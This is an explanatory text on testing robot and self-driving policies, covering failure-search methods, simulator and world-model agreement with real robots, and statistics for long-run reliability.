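To check the results, they compared the generated failures with 1,000 failures from random simulation. Coverage is the share of those 1,000 with a generated failure nearby. The aircraft in the table is a simulated F-16 whose autopilot must avoid hitting the ground.

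| | Lander: runs that failed | Lander: coverage | F-16: runs that failed | F-16: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-based sampling | 67% | 88% | 69% | 98% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% | 41% | 0.2% |

Adaptive stress testing made the lander miss the pad more often, but nearly always in the same way. The diffusion model found both main types of failure, with a budget of 100,000 runs instead of 2 billion.

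Simpler distributions can also misrepresent the proportions of different failures. The cross-entropy method, for example, repeatedly refits a simple distribution to the worst samples. In one driving scenario in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), it produced too few examples of some failures and too many of a relatively rare one.

### Tests of a commercial truck planner

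Researchers developed most of these methods on simple driving programs. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026), a project with Torc Robotics, applied two of them to a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. In the simulated scenario, a car cuts in front of the truck while noise distorts the truck's estimate of the car's position. At a distance of 50 metres, the error along the road has a standard deviation of 2 metres.

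With random noise, the Intelligent Driver Model, the car-following formula from the nuPlan comparison, crashed in 40.1% of runs. The commercial planner never crashed:

| Method | Test runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

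Each search had used 1,000 training runs before these tests. Even so, both found collisions, while random simulation used more runs and found none.

The 94.6% measures how well the agent had learned to cause crashes. The percentages are not crash rates for trucks on the road, because the searches chose the noise to cause collisions and Warner and colleagues did not weight the results by p(x)/q(x). The noise model is also a deliberate upper limit on the errors a sensor may make, not a measurement of a real sensor, and the tests cover one type of manoeuvre in a simulator. Random simulation produced no collisions in 2,000 runs, but this is weak evidence of safety because it is compatible with a collision rate of about one in 670 runs.

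The log-probabilities help identify which collisions deserve attention. A value closer to zero means the noise was more likely, so the collisions found by the diffusion model were far more plausible than those found by the stress-testing agent. The comparison is not exact, because the log-probabilities are summed only up to the collision and the runs may differ in length. Each collision cost about 2 cents of computing to find with the stress-testing agent, compared with 52 cents with the diffusion model.

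The diffusion-based tests produced nine collisions. Nine out of 300 is 3.0%, below the published 3.1%. Warner and colleagues classed four as unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake at more than 7 m/s², beyond its physical limit. For example, a truck closing on a car at 10 m/s with a gap of 5 metres needs to brake at 10 m/s². They attributed the other five collisions to the planner because the necessary braking was within the limit.

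On average, the crashes became unavoidable only 0.23 seconds before impact, when the required braking passed the limit. The truck might have avoided some of them by slowing down earlier. A second warning sign, a time to collision below 1.5 seconds, appeared 2.24 seconds before impact on average. It also appeared in ten runs that ended without a collision, so an alarm based on it would have been wrong about half the time.

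Warner and colleagues then looked for common patterns in 300 collisions caused by the stress-testing agent. They condensed the noise from these collisions into three typical sequences, and replaying them caused collisions in every scenario they tried. An engineer can examine three sequences much more easily than 300, although these three came from the method that tends to repeat itself.

### Searching for failures of robot arms

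Researchers testing robot arms usually vary the starting scene rather than the noise at every step, which leaves far fewer variables to search. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) varied eight properties of a simulated pick-and-place task, including the object's mass, friction and size. Kim first did 20,000 runs, split evenly between two types of arm, then another 10,000 with one of them, a Franka arm, under conditions where it succeeded between 30% and 70% of the time.

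This is a search for the failure boundary, which Kim defines as the conditions with a 50% chance of success. Tests near the boundary are informative because their outcomes are hard to predict. At the fitted boundary, heavier objects need more friction, with a coefficient of about 0.56 for a 0.5 kg object and 0.82 for a 1 kg object. The extra runs raised the fitted model's AUROC for predicting failures from 0.754 to 0.780, a modest gain that may partly reflect the larger amount of data.

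In the first 10,000 Franka runs, the arm followed a fixed script and failed two thirds of the time, so failures were not rare. For a reliable robot, the 50% boundary can be a poor place to look for rare failures. A warehouse would never knowingly use the robot there, and the second stage skips the region where failures occur once in 10,000 picks.

*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varies 25 numbers that set the object positions, camera, lighting and colours to find scenes that the policy handles badly. To avoid finding the same failure repeatedly, the method sorts scenes into a grid according to the policy's internal activity at the start of the run. It gives the highest reward for adding a bad scene to a cell that has few of them so far.

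The search runs each scene four times and scores it zero if all four runs fail, because the scene may be impossible and provides no successful run for further training. This makes sense for improving a policy but is a disadvantage in a safety test. A scene with a true failure rate of 90% fails all four runs 66% of the time, so the search often scores the worst scenes zero.

Other searches change the objects or the images. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes a search for small changes in an object's shape that make policies fail at grasping, inserting parts or opening drawers. The method in *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) edits camera images and measures how unusual they are for the policy. Without new robot tests, it correctly predicted that a different table height would reduce the policy's performance more than a person in view.

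### Paired test systems

A real robot cannot perform the thousands of runs that these searches need, so *Where Success Breaks* (2026) uses a digital twin, a simulated copy of the robot and its workspace. But a simulator can produce failures that would not occur on the real robot and miss some that would. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines many tests that are easy to run with a few that are harder to run.

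One method trains a model on the results of resource-intensive tests to predict the risk of each new scenario, then adjusts the prediction using less intensive tests of similar scenarios. The size of the adjustment depends on how closely the results of the less intensive tests track the predicted risk. The method also favours scenarios unlike those already tested. In experiments, it found up to twice as many failures as random selection and other search methods.

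Parashar and colleagues used a simulator to guide tests of a real four-legged robot that had to follow speed commands. They ran 30 tests, 10 chosen at random and 20 chosen by their method. About 20% of the tests revealed severe errors, compared with none for a competing method, but the researchers repeated the experiment only twice.

A test that takes less compute adds little to the search if it is a poor substitute for the full test. The driving experiment used per-step evaluation on recordings as a substitute for closed-loop simulation. In the regions with failures, the per-step results had a correlation of only about 0.15 with the predicted closed-loop risk, so the method largely ignored them. Without its preference for new scenarios, the search kept finding the same failures.

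### What the disturbance model leaves out

Each of these searches covers only the conditions that the tester lets it vary. Warner and colleagues varied only the measured position of the nearest vehicle, so a search like theirs could not have found the fault behind the Uber crash, where the software kept reclassifying the pedestrian.

Estimates of rare-event probabilities are also very sensitive to the assumed size of the disturbances. Suppose a crash requires a Gaussian sensor error of at least 5 metres in one direction. With a standard deviation of 1 metre, the probability is about 1 in 3.5 million. If the true standard deviation is 1.25 metres, it is about 1 in 32,000, more than 100 times as high. Importance sampling does not correct an error in the assumed standard deviation, because its weights use the same p(x).

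The usual assumption of independent noise can be even more misleading. If each frame's error were independent and equally likely to be to the left or to the right, 100 errors to the left in a row would have a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰, but a knocked camera produces this sequence. Such correlated errors also weaken the argument that a sensor within Warner and colleagues' noise limits should be at least as safe as their simulations. A real sensor could have smaller errors that all point the same way, and a planner may handle those less well than larger errors that cancel out.

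Testers also can't easily tell how many kinds of failure a search has missed. Delecki and colleagues could measure coverage because their simulators were fast enough to produce 1,000 failures through random simulation. Random simulation of the truck planner produced no failures, so testers had nothing to compare the nine collisions with.

### The cost of long horizons

The number of possible disturbance sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. With ten choices per step, there are 10¹⁰⁰ sequences of 100 steps. The largest problem that Delecki and colleagues solved had 1,200 variables, with six sensor errors at each of 200 steps. One hour of robot operation at 50 commands a second, with three errors per step, would have 540,000 variables.

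Adaptive stress testing handles this growth better than methods that search over complete sequences, because its agent learns a rule for choosing the next disturbance based on the current state. It still has to simulate every step of every run, so at real-time speed, 2,000 one-hour runs on one simulator would take 83 days.

Importance sampling also becomes unreliable over long runs, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. Suppose pushes to the left and right are equally likely in reality, but the tester makes 60% of them go left. Each push to the left then has a weight of 0.5/0.6, and each push to the right 0.5/0.4. A typical run has a weight of 0.13 after 100 steps and about two billionths after 1,000, even though the average weight over all possible runs is still 1. The estimate then depends almost entirely on a few extremely rare runs that the tester will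 probably never see.

Testers can shorten the search by starting from a saved state just before a risky moment, such as the gripper closing on a bottle. To estimate P, they also need to know how often the robot reaches that state. A short search can miss slow failures, such as the cubic machine's escape under a bias of 0.04.

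## Can a simulator replace the real world in closed-loop tests?

A failure found in a simulator matters only if the real robot would fail in the same way. Researchers check this by running the same policies in simulation and on the real robot. In studies from 2025 and 2026, policies often ranked in the same order in both, but many of the simulated success rates were off by 10 to 30 percentage points. Most of the evidence comes from runs of about a minute or less.

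### What a simulator must supply

After every action, a closed-loop simulator has to compute how the robot and objects move, render what the cameras would record, and move any people or vehicles that would react.

A physics simulator calculates all this from a model that engineers build. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) describes one for a low-cost arm that puts household objects into a bin or next to each other. The policy sends a command 30 times a second. After each command, the simulator calculates contact forces and movements in eight smaller steps, then draws new images for the overhead and wrist cameras. It tracks the position of every object, so it can also check whether the task succeeded. The results depend on the values engineers enter for each object. Hickok's real plastic bin was far lighter than the simulated one, and the real arm kept knocking it out of place.

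A reconstructed scene is built from recordings of a real place. Gaussian splatting, a common technique, represents the scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs that a computer can draw from any viewpoint. In a driving test, the planner chooses a path, a vehicle model moves the car a short way along that path, and the reconstruction supplies the camera images from the new position. Other cars repeat their recorded movements or follow a simple formula. *Point as Skeleton* (2026) notes that such images are most reliable near the recorded route. They get worse when the car drifts off course, which is when the test matters most. For robot arms, a reconstruction usually supplies the images while a physics engine moves the objects.

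A learned world model replaces a simulator's physics and rendering with a network that predicts video. *PiL-World* (Ma, Su et al., 2026) connects one to π0, the vision-language-action model. In each round, π0 predicts an action chunk, and a program marks on the head-camera image where the grippers should go. The world model then generates the next 15 frames for every camera, and π0 receives the last of them as its new observation. The program also gives π0 the commanded joint positions as if the arm had reached them, even if an obstacle would have stopped a real arm. The world model doesn't output object positions, so a person or another model has to judge success from the video.

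Some simulators combine these methods. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes OmniDreams, which generates camera images inside the AlpaSim driving simulator while AlpaSim simulates the traffic and physics.

### Drift in learned world models

A world model trains on real video, but in a closed loop it has to continue video that it generated itself. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) explains that this mismatch makes errors accumulate. Behaviour cloning has the same problem, so when a cloned policy is tested in a world model, both the policy and the model can drift.

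*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the drift by comparing 40 seconds of generated video with real recordings. PSNR measures how closely the pixels match, so higher is better. FVD measures how much the generated videos differ from real ones in appearance and motion, so lower is better.

| World model | PSNR, first 8 s | PSNR, last 8 s | FVD, first 8 s | FVD, last 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
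| SVD | 14.1 | 6.9 | 174 | 444 |
| Cosmos 2.5 | 13.7 | 12.8 | 203 | 290 |
| Wan 2.1 | 14.5 | 13.4 | 197 | 321 |
| Wan 2.1 with added memory | 19.8 | 17.4 | 35 | 98 |

SVD did slightly better than Cosmos on both measures in the first eight seconds but was far worse by the end. Ranking world models on short clips can therefore give the wrong order, much as ranking policies by per-step score can. The added memory keeps the first frame and a selection of later ones, which gives the model a record of what the scene looked like. The memory slowed the deterioration but did not stop it.

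Even sharp, steady video can show the wrong outcome. *ProWorld* (2026) describes a gripper that misses an object, but the video then shows a successful lift. Such errors make a policy look better than it is, while others make it look worse. Jeon and colleagues describe a policy that picks up the right object but cannot place it because the object vanishes from the video. Someone who sees only the final result would blame the policy for the failure.

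### Separating the model's errors from the policy's

Replaying real actions removes the policy from the test:

1. Record a run on the real robot, including every action.
2. Give the world model the first images and the recorded actions, but none of the later images.
3. Compare the generated video with the recording, and note when they first disagree about something that matters, such as whether the gripper is holding the battery.
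4. Repeat this for many runs, including failed ones. A simulator in which every grasp works would pass a test made up only of successes.

*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) proposed measuring agreement between real and generated video in this way. Jeon and colleagues did so for 256 recorded runs, each over 20 seconds. The test also works for physics simulators. *R2S-Eval* (2026) replayed about 500 real runs for each of seven tasks, and 93% to 100% of them succeeded in simulation.

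Replaying recorded commands in a simulator does not show how the simulator will behave with the policy in the loop. Take the machine from earlier, whose next state is 1.2x + u, and suppose a simulator wrongly uses 1.18x + u. If we replay the commands that imitator A gave the real machine from x = 1, the simulated state after 14 steps is 0.09, while the real one was 1.15. If A instead controls the simulator directly and reacts to its states, the simulated state is 0.87. The simulator looks less accurate in the replay after 14 steps, but the closed-loop test is eventually more misleading because the simulated machine settles back towards zero, while the real one eventually breaks.

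It therefore also helps to run the policy in both the simulator and the real world from the same starting images. Ma, Su and colleagues did this for 154 subtasks of three tasks for two-armed robots, such as stacking bowls. They also had people mark the first obvious error in each generated video. On average, it came 70% of the way through with their model and 42% with an earlier one, Ctrl-World. If the policy fails only after the first obvious error, the test provides little evidence about the policy.

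On the real robot, the policy succeeded in 50% to 97% of subtasks, depending on the task. Ctrl-World's estimates of these success rates were off by 63 percentage points on average, and PiL-World's by 12. PiL-World had trained on failed runs as well as successful ones, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of including the failed runs.

### RoboArena's comparisons on real robots

To check a simulator's ranking, researchers need a reliable ranking from real robots. One laboratory can usually test only a few tasks in a few scenes, so *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spread the work over seven universities that own the same type of robot arm.

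An evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction, and runs two policies from closely matched starting positions without being told which policies they are. The evaluator scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100, says which did better, and explains why. A statistical model then combines these preferences into one ranking. In its basic form, the model gives each policy a strength θ and sets the probability that policy A beats policy B to 1/(1 + e^(θB − θA)). A policy whose strength is 1 higher than its opponent's therefore wins about 73% of comparisons. The RoboArena version also accounts for task difficulty, since two policies are hard to tell apart if both fail.

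Atreya and colleagues collected 612 pairwise comparisons of seven policies. After each comparison, the evaluator also ran the other five policies on the same task, which made 4,284 rollouts in total. RoboArena's ranking from the pairwise comparisons matched the ranking from all the rollouts better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good match. This check somewhat favours RoboArena, because its ranking shares tasks, evaluators and some rollouts with the ranking it was checked against.

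The method ranks policies but cannot measure how often one would fail in a particular warehouse. Evaluators choose the tasks, so the average progress score depends partly on their choices. Atreya and colleagues also point out that the design makes it hard to vary a single condition, such as the camera angle, on its own.

### How closely simulated and real rankings agree

Besides rank correlation (ρ), most studies report Pearson's correlation (r), which is 1 if simulated and real success rates lie on a rising straight line. Many also report the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, this metric takes the largest gap in real success rate between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these gaps over all policies. Swapping two policies with nearly equal real success rates therefore adds little to the score.

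Hickok ran each of five policies on 45 layouts, once in simulation and once on the real arm, for 225 rollouts in each setting. None of the policies had trained on real data from this set-up. One was an agent in which a language model writes code to control the arm and uses another of the five policies, Galaxea 0.5, for grasping.

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
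| Language-model agent | 84% | 64% |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% |

The two rankings are identical (ρ = 1). A random ordering of the policies would match the real one once in 120 times. But the bottom three real results are only four successes apart, so their order could easily change if Hickok repeated the experiment.

A larger study found weaker agreement. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared five policies in three physics simulators, using 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real rollouts. The average ρ was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM. VLA-Arena ranked the policies in the same order as the real tests when the wording of the instructions changed, but its ranking had no correlation with the real one when lighting and image quality changed.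 Each real ranking used at most 45 rollouts per policy, so noise in the real results may explain some of the disagreement. Training the policies briefly on data from REALM raised REALM's average ρ to 0.88.

SIMPLER's low figure contrasts with the strong agreement its developers reported in 2024. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) tested it on five other checkpoints over 3,876 episodes and got a result equivalent to ordering eight of the ten pairs correctly. These results support Gao and colleagues' advice to recheck a simulator whenever the policies or conditions change.

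World models have produced some of the highest correlations with real-world results. Jeon and colleagues ran eight policies in a world model, starting from images recorded for RoboArena, and compared their scores with the RoboArena leaderboard. Over 4,186 generated rollouts of 30 seconds each, ρ was 0.97 and r was 0.989. The test took 100 hours on one type of data-centre processor. A vision-language model scored each video from 0 to 5 and gave credit for progress made before the video went wrong. This is a sensible way to limit the effect of drift, but it measures progress rather than success rate.

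*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a similar correlation, r = 0.983, for six RoboArena policies and 540 evaluations. In that test, the world model received the actions recorded on the real robot. The result shows that the model can predict how a recorded run ends, but the policies never had to react to generated images.

A high r can also come from a few extreme policies. *Tacinf* (2026) reported r = 0.998 across eight policy variants, which fell to 0.961 without the two that never succeeded. The choice of tasks also affects the correlation. One policy in *X2Real* (2026) had a correlation of 0.96 across general tasks, but 0.74 once the researchers included three precision tasks, on which it did badly in simulation.

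### Pseudo-simulation in driving

A full closed loop is slow because each image depends on the previous action. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten et al., 2025) avoids this by rendering a set of possible later views before the test begins. Its benchmark, NAVSIM v2, extends the rule-based score described earlier.

The first stage is much like the original four-second NAVSIM test, but other vehicles now react to the car. In the second stage, the planner plans another four seconds from each of several pre-rendered scenes. These scenes start at positions around where the human driver was after four seconds. The positions are 0.5 metres apart sideways, up to 2 metres on either side, and 5 metres apart along the road.

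Views closer to the end of the planner's own path count more. A view d metres from that endpoint gets the weight exp(−d²/0.2), and the weights are then scaled to add up to 1. Suppose the path scores 0.8 in the first stage and ends 0.1 metres from one view, where the planner scores 0.9, and 0.4 metres from another, where it scores 0.3. The weights are 0.68 and 0.32, so the second-stage score is 0.71. Multiplying the two stage scores gives an overall score of 0.57.

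The second stage tests whether the planner can recover after leaving the human's path, so a test like this would probably expose imitator A. Pseudo-simulation also needs only 13 plans per scene on average, compared with 80 for an eight-second closed-loop run, and the planner can compute the second-stage plans in parallel. Preparing the views takes one to two hours per scene, but every planner can then use them.

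Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues compared the two-stage scores of 83 planners with their closed-loop scores in the nuPlan simulator. The correlation was r = 0.89, against 0.83 for a single stage. The gain is useful but modest, and the 46 learned planners were all versions of two designs. The planners also received exact maps and positions, so the comparison did not test the rendered images. In a separate check that did, a camera-based planner scored 62.3 on real first-stage images, 61.0 on rendered copies of them and 44.2 on the displaced views, which suggests that the displacement caused most of the drop.

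The reference in this study was another simulation, which lasted eight seconds. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues do not claim that their score predicts real driving. A planner that recovers from one displacement may still drift over several minutes.

### Predicting failure rates and longer runs

A correct ranking is enough to choose between two policies, but someone deciding whether to deploy a robot needs to know how often it will fail. Hickok's simulator predicted that the best policy would fail 16% of the time, and it actually failed 36% of the time. The simulator underestimated failure rates by 21 percentage points on average, but adding 21 points to each prediction would still leave errors of up to 12 points.

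Some simulators underestimate real-world success, so Hickok's suggestion to treat simulated success as an upper limit may be right for this simulator but does not apply to all of them. In *SimFoundry* (2026), a policy that always stacked the dishes on the real robot succeeded only 34% of the time in simulation, although the simulator ranked the three policies on that task correctly. In *DREAM* (2026), success rates in a reconstruction were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points too low, but the ranking was again correct. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), the better of two policies also scored higher in reconstructed scenes in eight of nine comparisons, though the average error was 31 points.

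The same gap appears in safety tests. *MANIGUARD* (2026) found that simulation correctly predicted which of three policies were safer, but not how often each behaved unsafely. Simulation can still reveal specific unsafe behavior. For example, one policy knocked an object over before opening a drawer, both in simulation and on the real robot.

A few real runs can correct a simulator's estimate. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes SureSim, which combines many simulated runs with a small number of real ones from the same starting conditions. The benefit depends on how well the simulator predicts the outcomes of individual runs. In an idealised calculation with unlimited simulated runs, a correlation of 0.9 between paired simulated and real outcomes makes each real run as informative as about five real runs without simulation. In Hickok's data, the correlation across all 225 pairs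 is about 0.46, so each real run would be as informative as about 1.3. A simulator can therefore rank policies perfectly and still do little to improve an estimate of the failure rate.

All this evidence comes from short runs. Hickok's time limits were 30 seconds for most tasks and 75 seconds for the longest. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) ranked eight versions of a policy accurately, but it underestimated their success rates and used episodes of only eight seconds. The team describes generating consistent video of a minute or more as a future milestone.

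A simulator's small errors in a short test also become large over a long one. Suppose a robot does 120 half-minute tasks in an hour and completes 99% of them, while a simulator predicts 98%. The robot has a 30% chance of getting through the hour without a failure, but the simulator's prediction implies 9%. Physics simulators can at least run for hours without their images deteriorating. But none of these studies compared runs of that length, so we don't know whether the simulators' rankings or failure rates still match a real robot's after an hour.

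## How long must a test run, and how should it be scored?

Ten trials are too few to reliably distinguish a robot that completes 99% of its tasks from one that completes 98%, because either would probably succeed every time (with chances of 90% and 82%). Over 100 tasks in a row, the chances of completing every task fall to 37% and 13% if failures are independent.

Separate trials also miss whatever carries over from one task to the next. Before each trial, a person normally returns the arm and the objects to their starting places, which erases small errors before they can add up. *Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026) tested a policy with and without such resets. A low-cost arm moves a cube from a table to a tray with one policy and back with another, so each task sets up the next. The first policy succeeded in 10 of 10 trials when a person placed the cube, but in 28 of 47 in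 continuous operation. A policy with a true success rate of 60% would succeed in 10 of 10 trials less than 1% of the time, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

When Telrandhe and Sharma first ran the policy continuously, it failed all five attempts because each began wherever the arm had last stopped, whereas every demonstration began from the same home pose. They then made the arm return to that pose between attempts. This return is also a reset, but the robot does it alone, so a test can fairly include it if the time it takes is counted. In their sessions, returning to the home pose and checking where the cube was took about a quarter of the robot's time.

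A sensible rule is to test a robot for as long as it must work between planned human visits, allowing only resets it can do itself. The score needs at least two numbers, one for speed and one for how often people had to help, because a robot can improve either at the expense of the other.

### One hour of packing

*Habilis-β* sets out a protocol of this kind. The robot repeats a task for an hour, and testers record an intervention in two cases: a timeout, when the robot has not finished a task within a set limit, and an abort, when the operator stops it, for example with the emergency stop. After either one, they reset the robot and the run continues. The two scores are

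tasks per hour = successful tasks / hours of running

mean time between interventions = running time / number of interventions

Tommoro Robotics, which developed Habilis-β, ran the tests itself. The table shows its results for the humanoid that packs items into boxes on a moving conveyor. The last column is calculated with the second formula.

| Policy | Training data | Tasks per hour | Mean time between interventions | Interventions |
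|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | standard | 19 | 46.1 s | 78 |
| GR00T N1.5 | standard | 33 | 53.7 s | 67 |
| GR00T N1.5 | play and cyclic | 63 | 78.2 s | 46 |
| π0.5 | play and cyclic | 79 | 94.6 s | 38 |
| Habilis-β | play and cyclic, sped up | 124 | 137.4 s | 26 |

Much of the gap between the first and last rows, which is the company's headline comparison, comes from the training data. Play data records a person using the robot to move objects around without a particular task in mind. Cyclic data records the same task many times without a break, so it includes the untidy states that one repetition leaves for the next. With both kinds of data, π0.5 went from 19 to 79 tasks an hour, more than half of the way to Habilis-β's rate.

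Habilis-β's 26 interventions are also too few for a precise average. If interventions occur independently and at a constant rate, the 95% interval for the true number per hour is about 17 to 38, which gives a mean time between them of 95 to 212 seconds. The interval for π0.5 with standard data is 37 to 58 seconds, so Habilis-β clearly did better. With the play and cyclic data, π0.5 needed 38 interventions, and its interval of 69 to 134 seconds overlaps Habilis-β's. Two equally reliable robots would show a gap at least as large as the one between 26 and 38 about one time in six.

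Habilis-β completed 124 tasks and π0.5 completed 79, a difference too large to be chance. Habilis-β worked faster, making about 150 attempts in the hour compared with 117 for π0.5. Habilis-β needed help on 17% of its attempts and π0.5 on 32%, a much clearer gap than the difference in time between interventions.

Speed had a stronger effect in simulation. When Tommoro sped up the demonstrations, Habilis-β's throughput rose from 250.5 to 572.6 tasks an hour and its success rate hardly changed, but the mean time between interventions fell from 72.4 to 39.2 seconds. The robot was about as reliable on each task but reached its failures sooner because it worked faster. A warehouse with a fixed number of parcels to pack would care about interventions per hundred parcels, while a technician looking after several robots would care more about interventions per hour.

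The time limit also affects the mean time between interventions. In simulation, the limits for the three tasks were 15, 15 and 30 seconds, an average of 20. GR00T N1.5 with standard data succeeded 0.5% of the time, and its mean time between interventions was 20.4 seconds. A robot that never moved would score 20 seconds. If the limits were tripled, it would score 60, more than Habilis-β scored under the existing limits. Its tasks per hour would still be zero, which is a good reason to report both measures.

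Testers can also raise the score by helping less. In their survey of physical AI, Gao and colleagues say that fewer interventions may reduce cost, but warn that withholding necessary help can make a robot less safe or stop it from finishing. In the packing test, the operator decided when a trial had timed out or needed to be aborted. When a company tests its own model against others, it would be better if the operator did not know which model was running.

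Testers reset the robot after every intervention, so during the hour Habilis-β worked for a little over two minutes at a time on average. Some drift lasted longer because the piles in the supply bins kept shifting and shrinking, and the testers shuffled them only after five interventions in a row. In simulation, new objects appeared in random positions after every success, so little except the arm's position could carry over. The protocol therefore tests long-run drift properly only for robots that are already reliable enough to run for long periods without intervention.

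### Time-to-success curves

In Arkhangelskiy's benchmark, a Franka arm moves items between bins. For each item, the benchmark records T, the time since the robot placed the previous one. The main result is a curve, F(t), which gives the share of items that the robot places within t seconds.

Hard failures have infinite times, so the curve never reaches 100%, and the remaining gap is the hard-failure rate. For an unfinished item, we know only that its time is longer than the time already spent. Statisticians call such a time censored and use the Kaplan-Meier estimate to include it.

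Suppose a robot attempts five items. It places three of them, after 10, 20 and 40 seconds, and drops one on the floor. The fifth is still in progress when its episode ends after 30 seconds. The estimate multiplies together the shares that remain unfinished:

1. At 10 seconds, one of the five items succeeds, which leaves 4/5 unfinished.
2. At 20 seconds, one of the remaining four succeeds, which leaves 4/5 × 3/4 = 60%.
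3. At 30 seconds, the censored item leaves the calculation and the share stays at 60%.
4. At 40 seconds, one of the two items still in the calculation succeeds, which leaves 60% × 1/2 = 30%.

The estimated success rate is therefore 70%. Counting the censored item as a failure would give 60%, and leaving it out would give 75%. The 70% estimate assumes that the censored item had the same chance of success as the other items that took at least 30 seconds. That is doubtful if the robot was repeating the same missed grasp and would have continued indefinitely.

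Tommoro counts a timeout as an intervention, while Arkhangelskiy treats it as a censored time, so their reliability figures are not comparable even for the same policy.

A curve also shows when a single score would mislead. Suppose robot A places 60% of items in 10 seconds and loses the rest, while robot B places every item in 40 seconds. A leads by 60% to zero after 30 seconds, but B leads by 100% to 60% after 60 seconds. The average time depends on the cut-off. If every time above 60 seconds counts as 60, A averages 30 seconds and B averages 40. With a cut-off of 240 seconds, A averages 102 and B still averages 40. The two curves cross, so each robot is better for some purposes, and their ranking depends on the score chosen.

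This happened with real policies. The benchmark includes 599 robot episodes and 396 in which a person controlled the same arm. That is about 35 episodes for most combinations of policy and object, and each episode contains many items. The operator did not know which policy was running. Three of the four policies came out close together, and each of them leads on at least one score:

| Policy | Items placed within 30 s | Average time, cut off at 240 s | Speed relative to a person | Chance of beating a person's time |
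|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.6 | 51% | 77.2 s | 13.3% | 9.5% |
| π0.5 | 47% | 77.7 s | 13.8% | 10.0% |
| ACT | 44% | 100.9 s | 10.5% | 13.4% |

ACT places an item very quickly more often than the other two policies do, but they overtake it by 30 seconds. The person averaged 10.5 seconds, about seven times faster than the best policies. SmolVLA, the fourth policy, was clearly the slowest at 165.8 seconds, and the operator had to make a safety stop in 18.6% of its episodes.

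Arkhangelskiy recommends the relative speed as the main score, and a separate test to decide whether two policies differ. The test measures the largest vertical distance between their curves for each object and averages it over the objects. In repeated draws from the data, it detected the difference between GR00T and ACT at least 80% of the time with 25 episodes per object, and between π0.5 and ACT with 30. Success rates at 30 or 60 seconds did not reach that detection rate with up to 30 episodes. No test could separate π0.5 from GR00T. The distance between curves doesn't show which policy is better, so the tester still has to choose a score for that.

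Few robotics papers come near these sample sizes. Arkhangelskiy reviewed 13 papers that follow the usual practice and found that they most often ran 10 to 20 trials per condition and that none reported confidence intervals. Measuring one success rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 380 trials. But more trials do not help if the set-up changes between policies. Swapping the sides of the camera and the bins changed GR00T's completion rate by 22 points, much more than the difference between the leading policies. The benchmark therefore switches between policies at random within the same session.

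### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a robot completes n independent tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e⁻ᵖⁿ, which drops below 5% when pn passes 3. So with 95% confidence, the failure rate is at most about 3/n. This is a simplified form of the formula behind the statistical certificates described earlier.

To show that a robot fails on fewer than 1% of tasks, a tester needs about 300 successes in a row. Showing that it meets He and colleagues' example threshold of one failure in 10,000 items takes 30,000 successes in a row, or 100 hours at 300 picks an hour. If the robot completes n tasks without failing, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. A single failure raises that limit to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs about 470 tasks instead of 300. The exact formula is better for very small samples. For Telrandhe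 and Sharma's 10 successes out of 10, it gives a failure rate of up to 26%, so that result is weak evidence of reliability even without any drift between tasks.

Self-driving cars show how long a test must run when failures are rare. The United States has roughly one fatal crash for every 100 million miles of driving. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does better, a company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A thousand cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take 16 months to drive that far.

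A safe car could easily fail this test:

| True rate of fatal crashes | Chance of none in 300 million miles |
|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 5% |
| Half | 22% |
| One tenth | 74% |

A car that is twice as safe as a human driver would probably have at least one fatal crash during the test. The company could still make its case by continuing to about 470 million miles without a second one. But it will almost certainly change the software before then, and the earlier miles count only if the new version is at least as safe as the old. Counting injuries or minor collisions gives an answer much sooner, but requires assuming that they predict deaths well. The search methods described earlier need far fewer runs, but those runs are mostly done in simulation and under assumed conditions.

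### Do failures cluster?

All these calculations assume that failures are independent. Suppose instead that a robot fails on 1% of its tasks, but always five times in a row. A burst then starts about once in 500 tasks, so the chance of 100 tasks without a failure is 82% instead of 37%. The tester also learns less from each failure. If the 26 interventions in the packing test had come in bursts of five, they would count as only about five independent events, and the interval around the average would be much wider.

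Telrandhe and Sharma looked for clustering of failures in five sessions in October 2026, totaling 51 minutes of robot time. In three sessions, the robot continued after a failure. In the other two, it asked for help after two failures in a row, which should be useful if one failure makes the next more likely.

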